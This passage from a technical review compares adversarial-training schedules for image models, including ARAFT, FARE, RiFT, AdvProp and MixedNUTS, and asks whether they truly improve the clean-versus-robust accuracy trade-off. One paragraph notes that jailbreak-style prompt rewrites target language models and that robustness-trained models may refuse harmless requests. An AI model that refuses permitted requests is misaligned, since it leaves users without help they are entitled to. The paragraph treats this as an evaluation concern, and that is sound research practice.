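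The anchor accounts for much of the difference. In a version of ARAFT without it, which also used an easier correct match, no checkpoint kept the drop in clean recall within 5 points. The most robust one had a robust recall of 50.8 and lost 11.1 points of clean recall. Doubling the anchor's weight reduced the drop in clean recall from 4.6 to 3.7 points and robust recall from 47.3 to 44.3, so the weight controls the trade-off, much like β in TRADES. Kira and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for plain adversarial training, and a lower weight on its ranking loss might have given it a usable checkpoint within the limit.

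The clean loss was much larger on new data. These are SuperVLAD's average recalls over four test sets, with each method at its most robust checkpoint:

| Method | Clean recall | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |

ARAFT lost 12.3 points of clean recall on average, with losses ranging from 1.6 points on one city dataset to 21.1 on a dataset with large changes in season and lighting. Fine-tuning the same model without attacks lost at most 6.5 points on any test set, so most of the loss comes from robustness. At 2/255, ARAFT is as robust as plain adversarial training and has 10 points more clean recall. At 4/255, it is 9 points less robust, so the better method depends on the attacks one expects.

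The robustness seems real. Using five times as many attack steps or several random restarts did not lower recall further, and a very large perturbation reduced it to zero, as expected. However, Kira and colleagues did not try gradient-free attacks.

They also tried freezing the first 4 or 8 blocks of the network's transformer. In short trial runs, this left robust recall at 0.15 or less within the 5-point limit, compared with 35.4 when the whole network could change. SAFT freezes far more weights but can train weights in any block. These results suggest that a network can become robust without changing most of its weights, as long as its early layers can change.

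### Vision-language and language models

ARAFT's anchor comes from FARE, a method for making CLIP robust. CLIP is a vision-language model that learned to match images with captions, and other systems use its image encoder to interpret pictures. FARE fine-tunes the encoder so that its output for an attacked image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. Because the outputs stay similar, a system built on the original encoder should need little retraining. FARE needs no labels, whereas an earlier method, TeCoA, trains on labelled images. According to Kira and colleagues' survey, PMG-AFT also keeps outputs close to the original model's, and LORE makes that closeness an explicit constraint.

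Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's encoders. On the car models at 4/255, a CLIP vision transformer reached only 4.9% clean and 3.0% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, but 86.7% and 58.6% with a gradual one. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised pretraining reached 73.4% and 19.1% with the same schedule. CLIP's pretraining was therefore a much better start for a robust classifier, but only with a suitable schedule. These experiments turned the encoders into ordinary classifiers, so they do not measure how well a vision-language model would still describe images or answer questions about them.

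Language models also go through ordinary pretraining before any adversarial training. Attackers typically rewrite a prompt to get an answer the model should refuse to give. Training a model to resist these attacks can lower its scores on ordinary benchmarks or make it refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every request would resist all such attacks but be useless, like the classifier in Zhang and colleagues' example that gives every input the same label. Robustness figures for language models therefore mean little without the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

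## Whether two-phase training shifts the trade-off or only moves along it

Some two-phase schedules give higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. That alone is weak evidence that they shift the trade-off, because lowering the weight on the robustness term in TRADES or adding clean images to each batch also raises clean accuracy, but reduces robustness. A method shifts the trade-off only if it raises either clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other, compared with a tuned baseline that uses the same network, the same data and about the same computing time. Researchers should run the baseline at several settings, from those that favor clean accuracy to those that favor robustness, and keep the best checkpoint from each run.

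Several settings are necessary because many methods raise one kind of accuracy and lower the other. Suppose a schedule gains 2 points of clean accuracy and loses 1 point of robust accuracy. If the baseline would lose 3 points of robust accuracy for the same gain, the schedule is 2 points more robust at equal clean accuracy and has shifted the curve. If the baseline would lose only half a point, the schedule is worse.

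Any method should also do better than choosing at random between a standard network and a robust one. For example, the standard network might have 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust one 85% and 55%. Tossing a fair coin for each image to decide which network classifies it gives 90% clean accuracy and, against an attacker who cannot predict the toss, an average robust accuracy of at least 27.5%. Compared with the robust network alone, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by at most 5.5 points, without any further training.

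A method can also improve the trade-off against weak attacks but not against stronger ones. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, the anchored method had higher recall than plain adversarial training on clean photographs and under attacks of size 1/255, for both models on all four test sets. At 4/255 and 8/255, plain adversarial training had higher recall. Both methods started from the same pretrained weights, so this comparison tests the anchor, not the two-phase schedule.

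### The reported gains

The table gives the difference in percentage points between each two-phase schedule and adversarial training without a clean phase.

| Result | Clean | Robust | Attack | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WideResNet, stopped early | +0.8 | +4.4 | PGD | Baseline probably past its peak |
| The same, ResNet-50 | −1.0 | −0.7 | PGD | Worse on both |
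| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, switch after epoch 100 | −0.7 | −1.5 | AutoAttack | Worse on both |
| AET (Wang and colleagues), CIFAR-10, PGD training | +2.8 | 0.0 | AutoAttack | Weak baseline, final checkpoints |
| TAET, CIFAR-10 with rare classes | +7.2 | +1.0 | AutoAttack | Final checkpoints |
| Jeddi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | +0.9 | +5.9 | PGD | Different networks, overfitted baseline |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | +6.2 | +2.8 | PGD | Baseline probably overfitted |
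| The same, ImageNet | +1.5 | −2.0 | PGD | Looks like a move along the curve |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, Swin on car models, gradual budget | +24.5 | +13.5 | PGD | Baseline learned very slowly |

Five of the nine results improve both clean accuracy and robustness, but none of the comparisons runs the baseline at several settings to trace its trade-off curve. The last row shows that a schedule can rescue a failing training run. A longer baseline run might have done as well.

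### What else could explain the gains

Early stopping alone can produce large gains in robustness. These are Rice and colleagues' results at the end of training and at the most robust checkpoint, with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere:

| Training | Robust, end | Robust, best | Clean, end | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 48.6% | 56.8% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.4% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
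| CIFAR-100, PGD | 21.4% | 28.1% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.5% | 37.3% | 49.5% | 63.0% |

On the CIFAR datasets, stopping training early to limit overfitting adds 6 to 8 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 1 point. Less overfitting could therefore explain a two-phase schedule's gain in robustness, but not a gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR.

Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned WideResNet-28-10 has 88.15% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, which has the same architecture, is 2 points less accurate on clean images but 5 points more robust. TRADES with a low weight on its robustness term gave about 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on a slightly larger network, so fine-tuning seems to have reached a different point on much the same trade-off curve.

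The CIFAR-100 result is harder to dismiss. If early stopping changed that baseline as much as it changed Rice and colleagues' smaller network, fine-tuning would be about 7.5 points more accurate than the baseline on clean images and about 4 points less accurate under attack. That could still be a better trade-off than the baseline offers, but nobody has measured how the baseline's clean accuracy varies with its robustness.

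Choosing a checkpoint without using the test images lowers robust accuracy only slightly. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training a PreActResNet-18 and reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint on the test images.

Learning rates also affect robust accuracy, and two-phase schedules often change them. With the same network, using 0.006 instead of 0.01 as the rate after the drop raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%. Raising the initial rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the best robust accuracy to 49.0%.

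Adversarial training can also be shortened without adding a clean phase. Using one-step attacks, Rice and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell, and finished with 46.8% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run. Tests of a two-phase schedule that saves time should therefore also compare it with a purely adversarial schedule that takes the same time.

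Whether a method appears to improve robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. In Wang and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 comparison, AET raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.88% to 41.46%, but the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. On MNIST, both networks kept about 97% accuracy under 20-step PGD, with AET 0.09 points ahead, but under AutoAttack AET fell to 46.49% and the other network to 48.74%. Other gains measured only with PGD could also shrink under AutoAttack.

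Pretraining may also use extra data or computing time, as it did for Jeddi and colleagues' best ImageNet network. A fair baseline would start from the same weights or train on the same images.

### Which explanations leave room for a schedule

No training schedule can help if no model can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on the data, or if the network is too simple to achieve both. A schedule is more likely to help when the problem is a shortage of training data, because the training procedure then determines which of many possible solutions the network reaches. Training on clean examples first might lead to a solution with higher clean accuracy. The linear regression of Raghunathan and colleagues is a good place to test this idea, because its loss of clean accuracy comes entirely from limited data.

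### Why the starting point makes no difference in linear regression

Suppose standard training ends at the minimum-norm solution for the clean examples. Gradient descent then continues from there on the augmented data, which contain both the clean and the perturbed examples. For half the squared error, each step with learning rate η is:

θ ← θ − η Σ (xᵢ·θ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The result follows in four steps:

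1. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Any part of θ that is perpendicular to all of those inputs therefore never changes.
2. Standard training starts at zero, so its solution is a combination of the clean inputs.
3. The augmented data still contain the clean inputs. The standard solution therefore has no part perpendicular to all the augmented inputs, and the second phase cannot add one.
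4. With a small enough learning rate, training converges to weights that fit every augmented example. Only one such solution is a combination of the augmented inputs. If there were two, their difference would be a combination of the inputs and also perpendicular to all of them, so it would be zero.

Training from zero weights on the augmented data satisfies the same conditions, so both runs end at the same weights. Those weights are the minimum-norm solution, because any other solution equals them plus a component perpendicular to them, which makes its norm larger.

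The earlier three-feature example shows this with numbers. The clean input is (0, 0, 1), the perturbed one is (1, 1, 0), and both have the correct value 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights change as follows:

| Steps on augmented data | From the standard solution | From zero | Clean error, standard start | Prediction for (1, 1, 0), standard start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
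| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.375, 1) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.44) | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 1 |

The clean phase saves time because the third weight is already correct, but it does not change the solution that training converges to. Stopping the second phase sooner gives a lower clean error and a worse prediction for the perturbed input. In this example, the length of the second phase therefore only determines where the result falls between the standard solution and the augmented one.

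Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. Robust self-training instead measures distance by how much the predictions change on typical inputs, which is why it reached a clean error of 0.09 in the same example.

The starting point does matter if the first phase includes data that the second phase lacks. Suppose we add the input (1, −1, 0), whose correct value is 1, to the first phase. Standard training then ends at (0.5, −0.5, 1). Fitting the perturbed example in the second phase adds 0.5 to each of the first two weights, which gives the true weights, (1, 0, 1). The model keeps what it learned from the extra input because that input is perpendicular to both of the others. Pretraining on additional data can therefore bring a lasting gain, unlike pretraining on the same data.

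The argument also fails if the second phase drops the clean examples. Training from zero on only (1, 1, 0) would end at (0.5, 0.5, 0), whereas the two-phase run would keep the third weight at 1. PGD training replaces every clean image with an attacked one, but the attacked image is close to the original, so the two runs would differ much less than in this example.

### Why deep networks can behave differently

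In a linear model, the directions in which training can move the weights depend only on the inputs. In a deep network, they also depend on the current weights, so a clean phase can change the directions available later. PGD also computes its attacks against the current network, so two networks with different starting weights train on different adversarial examples.

The optimiser can matter even in a linear model. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, so its updates are no longer simple combinations of the inputs. Jeddi et al. and Wang et al. both used Adam for their adversarial phases.

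Starting from a standard network may not help, and any benefit may not last. According to *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023), this starting point gives the robust network suitable internal features for clean images, but the features gradually drift from the originals during adversarial fine-tuning. The paper's method, ARREST, adds constraints to limit the drift. The anchor in place recognition has a similar purpose. After three epochs, the anchored models had lost 2.2 and 1.4 points of clean recall, far less than with plain adversarial training.

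### Adversarial examples first, clean images last

The reverse order can also recover clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained two image networks on ImageNet with PGD examples for 175 epochs and then with clean images for the remaining epochs. The smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, reached 81.7% clean accuracy with standard training and 78.2% with purely adversarial training. Finishing on clean images recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points lost. The larger network, EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.8% with the same two-phase training, 0.3 points above standard training.

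Their goal was clean accuracy, not resistance to attacks. The final clean phase may only have moved the networks back towards the standard-training end of the trade-off curve.

Xie and colleagues suspected that this phase also overwrites some of what the network learned from adversarial examples. Their main method, AdvProp, therefore trains on both clean and adversarial images throughout. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over a batch. These statistics differ between clean and adversarial images, so AdvProp normalises the two separately but uses the same other weights for both. At test time, it uses only the statistics from clean images.

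AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. Training on adversarial examples therefore doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, although this is only weak evidence about networks that must also resist attacks. With a five-step attack, each training update needs about seven forward and backward passes instead of one. Classifying an image afterwards takes no more computation than usual.

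### Retraining one layer on clean images

Robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT) makes a much smaller change to an adversarially trained network. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first look for a layer whose weights can change without much loss of robustness. For each layer in turn, they search for the change to its weights that most increases the loss on a fixed set of adversarial examples, limiting the change to 10% of the weights' overall size. In a ResNet-18, these changes lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points for one layer and 53.03 points for another.

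RiFT then trains only the least sensitive layer on clean images for ten epochs. Finally, it blends the old and new weights, choosing the blend with the highest clean accuracy whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original. These are the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Layers trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
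|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least sensitive layer (RiFT) | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most sensitive layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Clean accuracy rises by about 2 points whichever layers change, and the choice of layer preserves about 1 point of robustness. RiFT seems to shift the trade-off relative to this one baseline, but Zhu and colleagues chose checkpoints by test accuracy and did not use AutoAttack. The gain in clean accuracy is also much smaller with a better-tuned loss. On a TRADES network, RiFT raised clean accuracy by only 0.33 points, from 81.54% to 81.87%.

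The search takes about five passes through the data for each layer, or about 100 passes for a 20-layer network. Ten-step PGD training for 110 epochs takes about 1,200. RiFT therefore adds little compute, but it recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

### Combining a standard and a robust network

*MixedNUTS* combines the predictions of two already trained networks, one standard and one robust. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) noticed that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when correct answers under attack are compared with mistakes on clean images. The standard network can therefore correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes, while the robust network's prediction can prevail when an attack causes the standard network to err.

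The standard network assigns probability 1 to a single class. The combined probabilities are (1 − α) times the standard network's probabilities plus α times the robust network's, where α is at least one half. When the two networks disagree, the combined prediction follows the robust network if its probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for the standard network's class by more than (1 − α)/α.

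Suppose α is 0.6, so the required lead is 0.67. An attack makes the standard network give "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust network gives the correct answer, "cat", 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The totals are 0.51 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog", so "cat" wins. If the robust network had given "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, "dog" would have won.

MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's outputs, increasing large margins between the top two classes and shrinking small ones. The transformation has only three parameters. Choosing them and α for CIFAR-100 took about an hour on one graphics processor, most of it spent attacking 1,000 images, and neither network needed retraining.

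On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust network of the time and 0.87 points less robust accuracy, under AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the combination. It lost about 0.1 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, a far better trade-off than choosing between two networks at random. On CIFAR-10, according to *VanillaBench*, its clean accuracy is about 4.3 points below that of the best standard model, the smallest gap of any robust model in the ℓ∞ list.

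This is stronger evidence of a shift than any of the two-phase results, but MixedNUTS uses more resources than a single network. It stores both networks and runs them on every image, and the robust one must be trained first. The standard network may also have learned from more data. On ImageNet, for instance, it can be pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection.
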